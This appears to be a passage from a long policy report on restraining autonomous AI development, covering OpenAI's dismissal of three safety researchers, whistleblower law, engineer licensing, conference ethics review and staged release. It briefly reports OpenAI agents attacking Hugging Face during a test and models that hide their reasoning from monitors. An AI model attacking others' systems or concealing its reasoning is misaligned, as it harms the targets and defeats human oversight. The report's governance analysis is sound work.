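On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped write a 2025 paper arguing that labs should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers used such reasoning to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. During the summer, Balesni had campaigned inside the company for an agreement between labs not to build models that hide their reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's outside investigation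 of the attack, and Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier".

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to communicate with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate, simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

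OpenAI says the employees it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but did not publish details.

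The researchers deny leaking anything and say they received no written explanation. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he was dismissed for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt. Wang says she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

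Alexander writes that the accusations now seem false, a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. OpenAI's changing explanations and its choice of three prominent safety advocates count against it. But it was investigating a real leak, many other employees have criticised it publicly and kept their jobs, and it may have legal reasons for not giving details. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, leaves open whether the company had good grounds, but expects that either way the dismissals will discourage people from speaking.

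The effect on colleagues depends on what they think happened. Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. In a letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Later that month it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what it could publish. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said he would demand transparency from OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*.

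The dismissals also weaken Alexander's argument that bad publicity protects researchers. OpenAI dismissed three well-known specialists at once during a national debate about AI safety, and Google had dismissed its Nimbus protesters two years earlier. Dismissing dozens of the researchers who build the models would still harm a company far more.

### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes some of the worst things an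 autonomous agent could do, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. Companies may not retaliate for such reports or use contracts to prevent them, and the largest must provide an anonymous channel, much as the "Right to Warn" signers had asked. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

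An engineer who builds agents but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify for protection under these provisions. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients. The three OpenAI researchers might argue that the law protected the warnings they gave executives, but it would give Korbak little protection if his messages to METR were the real reason for his dismissal.

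Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's share offering, that should include staff who report that the company has misled investors about the safety of its agents. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in Congress in May 2025, would go further by protecting people who report to federal officials, Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no other law.

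None of these laws gives an engineer a general right to refuse dangerous work. California does protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, so she could refuse an order to have an agent break into another company's computers. Federal safety rules also let workers refuse some tasks that put them in immediate physical danger. But building a more autonomous agent is usually legal, and the danger is mostly to other people. If she reports the project to the attorney general and then declines to work on it, her employer can't punish her for the report but can generally dismiss her for the refusal, unless she can show that the refusal was a pretext for punishing the report.

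## Licensing AI engineers

Professional licensing could make it harder for an employer to replace an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous agent. If only licensed people may approve a certain kind of work, the employer can't turn to just anyone willing to approve it. And if a board can revoke the licence of anyone who approves unsafe work, other licensed people have a strong reason to refuse too.

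### The engineer's seal

Civil engineers in the United States already have this power. A licensed engineer puts her seal and signature on the drawings for a bridge or a large building, and officials will generally not issue a permit without them. Suppose a developer wants thinner beams to save money and the engineer thinks they would fail. The developer can fire her, but he then needs another licensed engineer to seal the drawings, and the replacement would be risking their own licence.

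In 1981, walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) recounts that an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change because he assumed a colleague would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri also revoked the licences of two engineers.

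A seal's weakness as a restraint is that the employer needs only one engineer's signature. If each licensed engineer had an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to approve a dangerous agent, a company that could ask 50 of them would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If most of its engineers refuse, a company may have too few people left to do the work, whether or not a seal is required. The signature itself is an obstacle only if the licensing board punishes the few who would sign.

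### Sharma's proposal

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to require a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Congress would create a federal board, which would decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks the definition must include training models and probably configuring them, but leaves open whether it includes compiling the training data or testing the result. Researchers in laboratories and contributors to open-source projects would not need a licence, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

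Applicants would have to complete accredited training, which should include safety and ethics, and prove their competence. The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for this process is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and considering public comments. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which could fine her, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence.

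A licence would also change how courts treat engineers. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether someone acted reasonably and may ignore what is usual in the industry. Courts instead judge doctors and other professionals by customary care, meaning what competent members of their profession do. Other members of the profession testify about what is customary. American courts have refused to apply this standard to programmers, partly because programmers have no licence.

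Suppose that a licensed engineer lets an agent delete a hospital's records without anyone's approval, and a patient is harmed. Under Sharma's proposal:

1. The patient can sue the engineer for malpractice, although they have no contract with each other.
2. Other AI engineers testify about whether a competent colleague would have required approval.
3. If she fell short of that standard and this caused the harm, she is liable, and her insurance pays.
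4. The board can discipline her whether or not the patient wins.

Employers would probably pay for the insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, so managers would have a reason not to ask for dangerous work. An engineer asked to do it could answer that it would be malpractice. Sharma's example is Meta, which could not make its engineers release a very capable open-weight model if the profession had prohibited this. In an interview that Fordham published, she adds that engineers could refuse as a profession to build facial recognition for the police. The profession could also prohibit agents that act without approval, but she does not propose this.

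### Narrower proposals

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet engineering licensure standards. Its examples of critical fields include energy, water, healthcare and transport. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who could gain work from such a rule, but it also has long experience with licensing.

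In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) suggests first licensing developers of systems that carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for policing. He reviewed research on ethical codes and found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. The ACM and IEEE, the two main associations for computing professionals, can expel a member who breaks their codes, but she can go on working. If the work required a licence, she could not continue after losing it. Mittelstadt also warns that employers will always constrain developers, so he wants rules for AI companies too.

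*Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) proposes a new regulated role, the "AI Architect", who would certify a product much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. An ordinary software engineer who objects to a product has few options, but an architect whose certificate the company needs is more secure, because she can point to duties she would be punished for ignoring.

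In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) propose a mandatory licence for developers of medium- and high-risk AI. National associations would keep registers of developers and maintain a professional code.

| Proposal | Who would need a licence | Would it cover an agent that runs a payroll unsupervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Builders of commercial AI products | Yes, if a company sells it |
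| NSPE | People responsible for AI with a direct impact on public safety | Probably not |
| Mittelstadt | At first, developers of higher-risk or public-sector systems | If a public body uses it or regulators consider it high-risk |
| Ní Fhaoláin and Hines | The architect who certifies a product | If the company needs the certificate |
| Strümke and colleagues | Developers of medium- and high-risk AI | Depends on its risk category |

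None of these proposals uses autonomy to decide who needs a licence. The payroll agent could lose its last human approval step without moving into a different category.

### A social dilemma among developers

Strümke and colleagues base their proposal on developers' incentives. Society would be better off if all developers refused unethical work, but a developer who refuses may lose her job to someone who accepts. She cares about society but cares more about staying employed, so she does the work. Strümke and colleagues think that solving this dilemma would also solve the similar one between rival companies, because no company could find people to build a harmful product.

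A licence affects the developer's choice in two ways. Let J be what she loses if her employer replaces her, and p the chance that it does. Let L be what she loses if the board takes away her licence, and d the chance that it does so if she agrees to the work. If m is the value she puts on keeping a clear conscience, she refuses when

pJ < m + dL.

Suppose losing her job would cost an engineer $500,000 and, without a licence, there is a 90 per cent chance that her employer would replace her if she refused to build an autonomous agent. Refusing then costs her $450,000 on average, so she refuses only if following her conscience is worth more than that to her. Now suppose a licence reduces the chance of replacement to 20 per cent, but also creates a 5 per cent chance that she loses a career worth $5 million if she agrees. Refusing now costs $100,000 on average and agreeing costs $250,000, so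 she refuses even if she doesn't care about ethics. But if the licensing board catches only one offender in a hundred, agreeing costs $50,000 on average, which is less than refusing, so she again needs some conscience to refuse.

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on enforcement. Sharma concedes that American medical boards lack money and staff and often fail to discipline bad doctors. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes may have less impact than they believe, and that nobody can run a controlled trial of the policy on whole societies.

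Their argument also assumes that the code forbids the work in question, so that an engineer's colleagues must refuse it too and her employer can't easily replace her. If the code permits unsupervised agents, a licence doesn't make it any safer for her to refuse to build them. The surveys do not show that most AI researchers would vote to forbid such agents. Strümke and colleagues don't want developers to decide alone what is ethical, so the public might insist on a stricter code. In that case the restraint would come from the public, and the profession would carry it out.

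### Software licensing in the United States

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) reports that the licence was unpopular with practitioners. The ACM opposed licensing as "premature" and thought it unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability.

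To get a licence, American engineers usually have to pass an examination in the principles and practice of their own field. Software engineering had no such examination until 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) records that NSPE developed it with IEEE-USA, the IEEE Computer Society and the Texas licensing board. NCEES, the national council that runs the examinations, reported in 2018 that it had held this one five times for 81 candidates in total. Only 19 people had registered for April 2018. The council reviews any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and it withdrew this one after the April 2019 sitting.

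IEEE-USA blames the low numbers partly on an examination in the fundamentals of engineering that candidates had to pass first. Many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it. Those who could pass it could instead go on to take the computer engineering examination, which also covers software design.

A more basic reason is that hardly any software engineers needed the licence. Most states have an industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees do engineering work on its own products without a licence, as long as they don't offer engineering services directly to the public. An engineer who designs a bridge for a city needs a licence, but one who designs brakes for a car manufacturer usually doesn't. The usual justification is that the manufacturer is already liable for its products. The exemption lets most engineers in American industry work unlicensed,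 including those who write software for the company that sells it.

Hadley concludes that this history is a bad sign for licensing AI developers. But the total of 81 candidates shows only that few people wanted a credential they didn't need. If the law had required software engineers to pass the examination, many thousands would have taken it. The episode is better evidence that such a requirement would be hard to introduce, since practitioners disliked the licence and their largest society opposed it.

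The exemption would matter even more for AI. Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic work on their own company's products, so nearly all of them would be exempt if lawmakers simply added AI to the existing list of engineering fields. A licence could restrain the frontier labs only if the law removed the exemption for AI. Carmakers and other manufacturers might oppose this as a threat to their own exemption.

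### Who would sign for an agent

Unlike a building, which has one final set of drawings that a licensed engineer can approve, an autonomous agent may combine a model from one company with tools from another and code that nobody has read.

A researcher who trains a general model at a frontier lab might not need a licence. Sharma includes training models in AI engineering but exempts research, and a frontier lab does both. If the board treated her as a builder because the lab plans to sell the model, she could certify that the training data had passed certain checks, or that the model had stayed below set limits in tests for dangerous capabilities. She couldn't certify that the model would be safe for running payrolls or defending a network, because she doesn't know which tools customers will give it. Sharma would also make whoever gives the final approval responsible for everything from the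 data to the safety testing. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, so that person would answer for far more work than she could check.

The exemption for research leaves a larger gap. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, not as a commercial product. Labs also do research with agents they don't sell. If a licence covers only commercial products, nobody has to sign for these agents, although they include some of the most autonomous in existence. The board could require a signature before a lab runs such an agent internally, but it would then be regulating the research that Sharma wants to leave free.

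Suppose a start-up buys access to the model and connects it to a client's email, bank account and customer database. Its engineer is more like a civil engineer. She knows what the agent can reach, how much money it can move and which steps need a person's approval, and she can sign for all of these. A licence would probably work best here, because the start-up decides how autonomous the agent is, and she could easily check whether it follows a rule about approval steps.

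But she can't vouch for the model. A structural engineer can rely on steel beams without inspecting every one, because the supplier certifies their strength and she can calculate what they will carry. No lab can certify that its model will ignore a malicious instruction hidden in an email. The lab may also replace the model a month after launch. NSPE holds that upgrades should meet the same standard of care as the original launch, so the AI engineer would have to test the agent again and sign for each new version. A cautious engineer might limit what the agent can do so that even a badly behaved model causes little damage, which is roughly what supporters of restraint want.

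An AI system that writes most of the code can't hold a licence or lose one, so a person would have to sign for its work. At Anthropic, code output per engineer has risen 45-fold since 2024. If a colleague needed half an hour a day to check an engineer's code then, the same check would now take 22 and a half hours. A licensed engineer could instead sign for the tests the code had passed and for limits on what it can access. She could also sign without checking, much as one officer approved Maven's suggestions in quick succession.

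Requiring a signature on code could also restrain autonomy directly. If the law said that no code may run on a client's systems until a licensed engineer has approved it, an agent that writes and runs its own code would be illegal, while one that uses only approved functions would not. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to respect this limit, and the law would penalize those who don't. But the rule would also stop a harmless agent from writing and running ten lines of code to sort a spreadsheet. The licensing board would be under pressure to accept one signature in advance for everything an agent might write, and if it did, the rule would restrain very little.

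### Objections and replies

Bryan Choi, another law professor, favours treating software developers as professionals in court. But he doubts that this suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no consensus on standards. Sharma replies that a profession would force engineers to develop standards. She adds that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that even incomplete standards can prohibit the worst behaviour. Her argument is persuasive for basic mistakes, such as testing a medical system on the data used to train it, but less so for autonomous agents, because engineers disagree about whether removing human approval is a mistake. Mittelstadt also points out that developers may never see the effects of their design choices and so can't easily learn which practices are safe.

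Customary care could even protect engineers who build risky agents. If most competent engineers let agents act without approval, an engineer who does the same has met the standard, and a patient who sues her will probably lose. Sharma counts this protection as a benefit, since it shields careful engineers from juries that don't understand the technology. But a board would need to set rules stricter than common practice to keep whatever the industry already does from becoming a legal defence.

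Critics also fear that established companies and engineers would capture the board. Professionals who control entry to their own occupation can keep their numbers low and their prices high. Sharma would give the board as many members from outside the profession as from within, leave enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, and use antitrust law against boards that restrict competition. She argues that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies or models, because an engineer can take her licence to a start-up.

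In AI, a captured board might be too lenient rather than too strict. Leading engineers hold a lot of stock in the labs, so if they sat on the board, a rule that delayed agents could cost them millions. Sharma's lay members would help, but many would depend on the engineers to explain what is technically possible.

Another objection is that the work would move abroad. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) argued that if AI could cause human extinction, licences in one country would be useless while other countries had none. Supporters could answer that the requirement could depend on where an agent is sold. A building in Texas needs a seal that Texas recognises even if someone drew the plans in London, and the United States could require an American signature for any agent sold there. Few large companies would give up the American market to avoid this, so the rule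 would protect American customers fairly well. But it would offer poor protection against extinction, because foreign labs could still build agents for their own research or governments, and unlicensed hobbyists could still run open-weight models at home.

Schneier, a security expert, sees the appeal of licensing AI engineers but is unsure it is feasible even now. Sharma expects it to take years. If writing the standards took as long as writing the psychiatrists' manual, a board that started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2032. A shorter first set of rules could come sooner, particularly after a serious accident. In the interview with Fordham, Sharma notes that doctors also opposed licensing until patients began to sue them in large numbers.

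### California's register of auditors

In 2026 California passed a law on registering AI auditors. It covers people who inspect AI systems, not those who build them. The 2025 version of the bill, AB 1405, required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law, and let people report auditors for misconduct.

A register is much weaker than a licence, because it lets the public see who does the work but doesn't by itself show that they do it well. It is also easier to introduce, because lawmakers don't have to decide which of a lab's employees are AI engineers. Hadley expects audits before release to be among the most effective policies for responsible AI, and suggests certifying or licensing the auditors. An outside auditor doesn't risk her job or stock by criticising a product, although she may lose a client. But Hadley notes that auditors would need tests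 and tools that did not exist when she was writing.

An auditor who refuses to approve an agent can stop its release only if the law requires an auditor's approval and the company can't find someone more lenient. Her refusal also comes after engineers have built the agent. The register doesn't give engineers a new right to refuse when a manager tells them to remove an approval step, though a critical audit report might help them persuade the manager to keep it.

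## Conference and publication rules

AI engineers have no licensing board, but conferences influence AI researchers' careers by deciding which papers to accept. Acceptance at the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), helps people get doctorates, university posts and jobs at AI companies. The conferences also treat acceptance as a credential. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows only one submission from authors who have never had a paper accepted at a major venue.

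A conference has no power over work that nobody submits to it. It can't stop a company from selling an agent or running one internally, and it can't stop a rejected paper from circulating. ICLR, for example, lets authors post their papers on public preprint servers during review and submit them elsewhere after a rejection.

### From impact statements to ethics flags

According to NeurIPS (2021), its rules began in 2020, when the organisers asked authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work and set up a separate review for papers that raised ethical concerns. In 2021 they added ethics guidelines and replaced the impact section with a checklist. A reviewer can put an ethics flag on a paper that raises an ethical concern, and the flag can bring in ethics reviewers with backgrounds in fields such as law or privacy. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*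 (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) says the organisers wanted these reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive".

The rules are still mild. NeurIPS authors must complete the checklist but no longer have to write an impact section. According to the conference's call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), these reviewers only advise the people who decide on papers, and the conference rejects papers for gross violations of its ethics code "in rare situations". ICLR authors must acknowledge a code of ethics, which ICLR describes as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules, but an ethics statement is optional.

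None of these conferences has a flag for autonomy. ICML's *Research Ethics* lists categories such as discrimination, harmful applications, privacy and legal compliance. It also says that authors may not need to deal fully with risks that arise when others apply a general-purpose method in unforeseeable or speculative ways. Researchers who taught an agent to work for days without help could easily claim this exemption, since their method would be useful for almost anything.

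Under its handbook, NeurIPS does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper on agents that run payrolls unsupervised would not break this rule.

### Rejections on ethical grounds

Conferences very rarely reject a paper for ethical reasons. The blog post *The Ethics Board* (Computational Complexity, 2021) quotes the NeurIPS organisers' account of 2020, when only papers with strong technical reviews went on to ethics review. ICLR published similar figures for 2023.

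| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 with strong technical reviews | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 8, all later accepted | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 | Not reported | 1, partly for ethical reasons |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | None reported |

NAACL, a conference on language technology, also rejected one paper after its ethics review in 2021, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. That makes seven rejections across the five cases, though there may have been others. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four papers on datasets, but left the decision to others. NeurIPS (2023) reported that 502 of 13,321 submissions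 were flagged, but not how many were rejected.

The conferences are much stricter with people who abuse peer review. In June, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 position papers, 18.4 per cent of those submitted, under its rule on AI-written text. ICML warns that it may reject every paper by anyone who writes an abusive one. The cases ICLR reported under its code of ethics in 2024 involved plagiarism, duplicate submission and collusion. Nearly all researchers condemn cheating, and it harms them directly, so organisers can punish it without much controversy. They couldn't count on similar support for punishing people who build autonomous agents.

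Reviewers also disagree about what deserves a flag. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, so a paper flagged by one had about a 13 per cent chance of being flagged by the other. These are small numbers, but an author with a flagged paper could reasonably expect reviewers at the next conference not to raise the concern again.

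### What authors change after a flag

Conferences might influence research without rejecting it if authors act on reviewers' concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by following flagged papers after their first review. The study used ICLR because it is the only one of the three conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews.

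Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a public index of research for later versions, which was difficult because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors. They read 601 likely pairs and kept 446 that were clearly the same project.

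For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted changes to data, models, evaluations or experimental design as changes of method, and changes to matters such as consent, access, release or oversight as changes of procedure.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
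| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83 per cent of cases, the authors did nothing about the concern or mainly rewrote how they discussed it. In the other 76 cases, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent, removing details that identified people or restricting access to data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version after the paper was rejected. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical problems.

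Three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview. The first called their own resubmissions "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and thought peer review served mostly to filter out papers. The second accepted some criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling, but saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. This author's team cut the disputed part and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people cannot represent the field, and those who agreed to talk may differ from the 22 who did not.

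The 83 per cent figure may make authors look more indifferent than they are, because some flags are mistakes. Both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent of the NeurIPS papers that received two ethics reviews in 2021. If the same share of the ICLR flags were mistaken, and no authors made substantive changes in response to a mistaken flag, then about 26 per cent of authors with a justified flag changed their methods or procedures, compared with 17 per cent of all flagged authors.

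Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that their study missed abandoned projects. They traced only 446 of the 1,857 papers, and some of the other 1,411 teams may have given up because of the flag. If a tenth of those teams did, 37 per cent of flags (217 of 587) would have led authors to change or drop their research. But researchers may also change a method for reasons unrelated to a flag, which would make the true effect smaller. Nishi and colleagues also did not examine papers on autonomous agents separately.

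They propose three remedies:

- Authors would confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and state whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess it without passing on the earlier review.
- Conferences would review the ethics of a project at an early stage, before the authors have collected data and run experiments.
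- Organisers would match papers with reviewers who know the subject, so that authors take their criticism more seriously.

Disclosure would make it harder for researchers to avoid a concern by submitting to another conference, but only if that conference also required disclosure. Early review suits agents better, because researchers decide at the design stage which steps need a person's approval. NAACL's chairs also wanted ethics review to happen before submission, as far as possible, and doubted that a conference committee was the right group to do it. Under either remedy, reviewers would still lack a standard for how much autonomy is too much.

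### Harm that authors recognise but don't reduce

Research on agents that attack computer systems shows how authors treat a danger that their agents' abilities directly create. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors had built such agents to test security.

| What the authors reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Protection for the experiment itself | 91% |
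| Recognition that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Release of the code or of offensive prompts | 50% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withheld or restricted code, for security reasons | 7% |

Authors recognised the risk of misuse in 31 papers, but in 24 of those they reported no concrete measure against it. Those who released code or prompts recognised the risk more often (70 per cent) than those who did not (44 per cent), so writing about a danger does not keep people from publishing the tool. Only two papers warned that better AI models would also make their agents easier to abuse.

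Peer review doesn't seem to have made much difference to whether papers discuss ethics. Happe and Cito compared 35 papers from an index of published research with 19 they found separately, mostly preprints. Discussion of ethics was about one and a half times as common in the second group, but with so few papers, none of the differences was statistically significant.

The audit covers what authors reported, so some may have taken precautions they did not mention. Most of the papers predate the stricter rules that six security conferences had adopted by 2026. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that handles ethics inadequately, and one of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to describe mitigations or list the risks they leave unmitigated. Happe and Cito expect the gap to persist, because authors can meet most of the requirements by documenting possible harms. They recommend asking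 specifically what the authors will release and how defenders can protect themselves.

### GPT-2 and staged release

Researchers can also limit the spread of a technology by withholding their results. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the decision, explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released a second version in May, a third in August and the full model, about twelve times as large as the first, in November.

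OpenAI hoped that others would follow its example. In August it predicted that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, would be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". But nobody else had to follow OpenAI's timetable, and CSET reports that several researchers replicated the work in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his replication in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. This is a small example of peers persuading someone to accept a norm, but they could do so only because they knew about his work.

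When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a model that hadn't been released. The nine months of preparation that staged release allowed may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. We can't tell which without a similar model that its developer released all at once. The delay also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, which sold no product based on GPT-2 and went on developing larger models.

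Staged release fails if the model leaks early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and that the trained model leaked 12 days later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes another weakness of staged release: outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets access. The board would take that decision away from the company, which stands to gain from it, but the company would first have to accept the board.

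### Secrecy

Over the following years, the leading labs began to withhold much more than trained models. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition as well as safety. The leading labs also publish less and less at the main conferences.

AI labs' secrecy about their methods depends more on employers' authority than on a professional norm. Zhang and colleagues found that most AI researchers think they should share at least a high-level description of their methods, but employees who disclose too much can lose their jobs. Secrecy can help hold back a dangerous technology, as when physicists withheld findings on nuclear fission, but a lab has good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret even if it sees no danger.

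Suppose Larkfield finds a way to make its agents work twice as long without help. It can use the method the same day, whether or not it publishes. Rivals might copy the method within three months if Larkfield publishes it, but otherwise they might need a year to discover it themselves or hire someone who knows it. Secrecy then delays the rivals by nine months without delaying Larkfield.

Larkfield gives up little by keeping its discoveries secret, because it still builds the agent and gains a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety or win customers. But if its rivals keep secrets too, Larkfield loses access to their discoveries. If two labs each make six discoveries a year, with no overlap, each can use twelve when both publish and only six when neither does. Widespread secrecy could therefore slow the labs as a group, though by less if they tend to make the same discoveries.

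Secrecy also makes a norm against autonomy harder to maintain, because people who follow it only if others do can't see whether engineers at other labs are following it. Outside researchers also can't examine how much an unpublished agent does without approval.

### If conferences refused papers on agents

NeurIPS could extend its weapons rule to research whose primary goal is to let agents act without human approval. Organisers could probably apply this rule more consistently than a general ethics flag, since they already search submissions for keywords such as "surveillance" to find papers that reviewers missed. But authors could present the same work as research on planning or office assistance, and Nishi's results suggest that many would rather rewrite an introduction than change a project. They could also post the paper as a preprint.

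The more basic difficulty is that companies build the most capable agents. Few universities can afford the computing power to train them, and the companies earn their income from customers, so it doesn't depend on conferences accepting their papers. No programme committee had to approve the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face or the versions of Claude that now write most of Anthropic's code.

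The labs still use published research, so a ban might slow them a little. If a fifth of their progress on agents comes from outside papers and a ban stops half of that work, progress falls by 10 per cent, and a one-year advance takes about six weeks longer. If researchers abandon only a tenth of the work and post the rest as preprints, the delay is about one week. The real share from outside papers is unknown, and it has presumably fallen as the labs rely more on their own unpublished research.

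A ban could have a larger effect through careers and expectations. Doctoral students need accepted papers, so many would choose other topics, and the labs would have fewer recruits who had already built agents. Researchers would also see from a public rule that their field disapproves of such work. Conference rules have influenced other organizations before. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up ethics reviews of their own projects and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. But companies can train recruits themselves, and managers who control an internal review can easily overrule it when a product is valuable.

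It's also unclear who would vote for the ban, because many conference organizers and reviewers work at technology companies. The two ethics review chairs at NeurIPS 2026 are from Microsoft Research and Intel. Opponents would also have a strong argument, since academics who study how agents fail often have to build them. If these academics stopped publishing, the labs would keep building agents and the public would know less about the risks.

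A narrower rule about releasing code seems more useful. Frontier labs don't need academics' code, but people with fewer resources may, especially if they can combine it with an open-weight model. Half the papers in Happe and Cito's audit came with code or prompts that anyone could reuse. A conference could require authors to share the code for the most dangerous agents only with reviewers and vetted researchers. The rule would make results harder for other scientists to check and wouldn't affect the labs' own agents, but it would restrict code that authors now routinely release.

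## Restraint in other sciences and professions

In 1940 American physicists kept their nuclear fission research out of print by sending papers to a committee of colleagues before publication. They had tried something similar in 1939 and failed within weeks. These two attempts and four cases from biology and medicine give some idea of when professional restraint lasts.

### Nuclear fission

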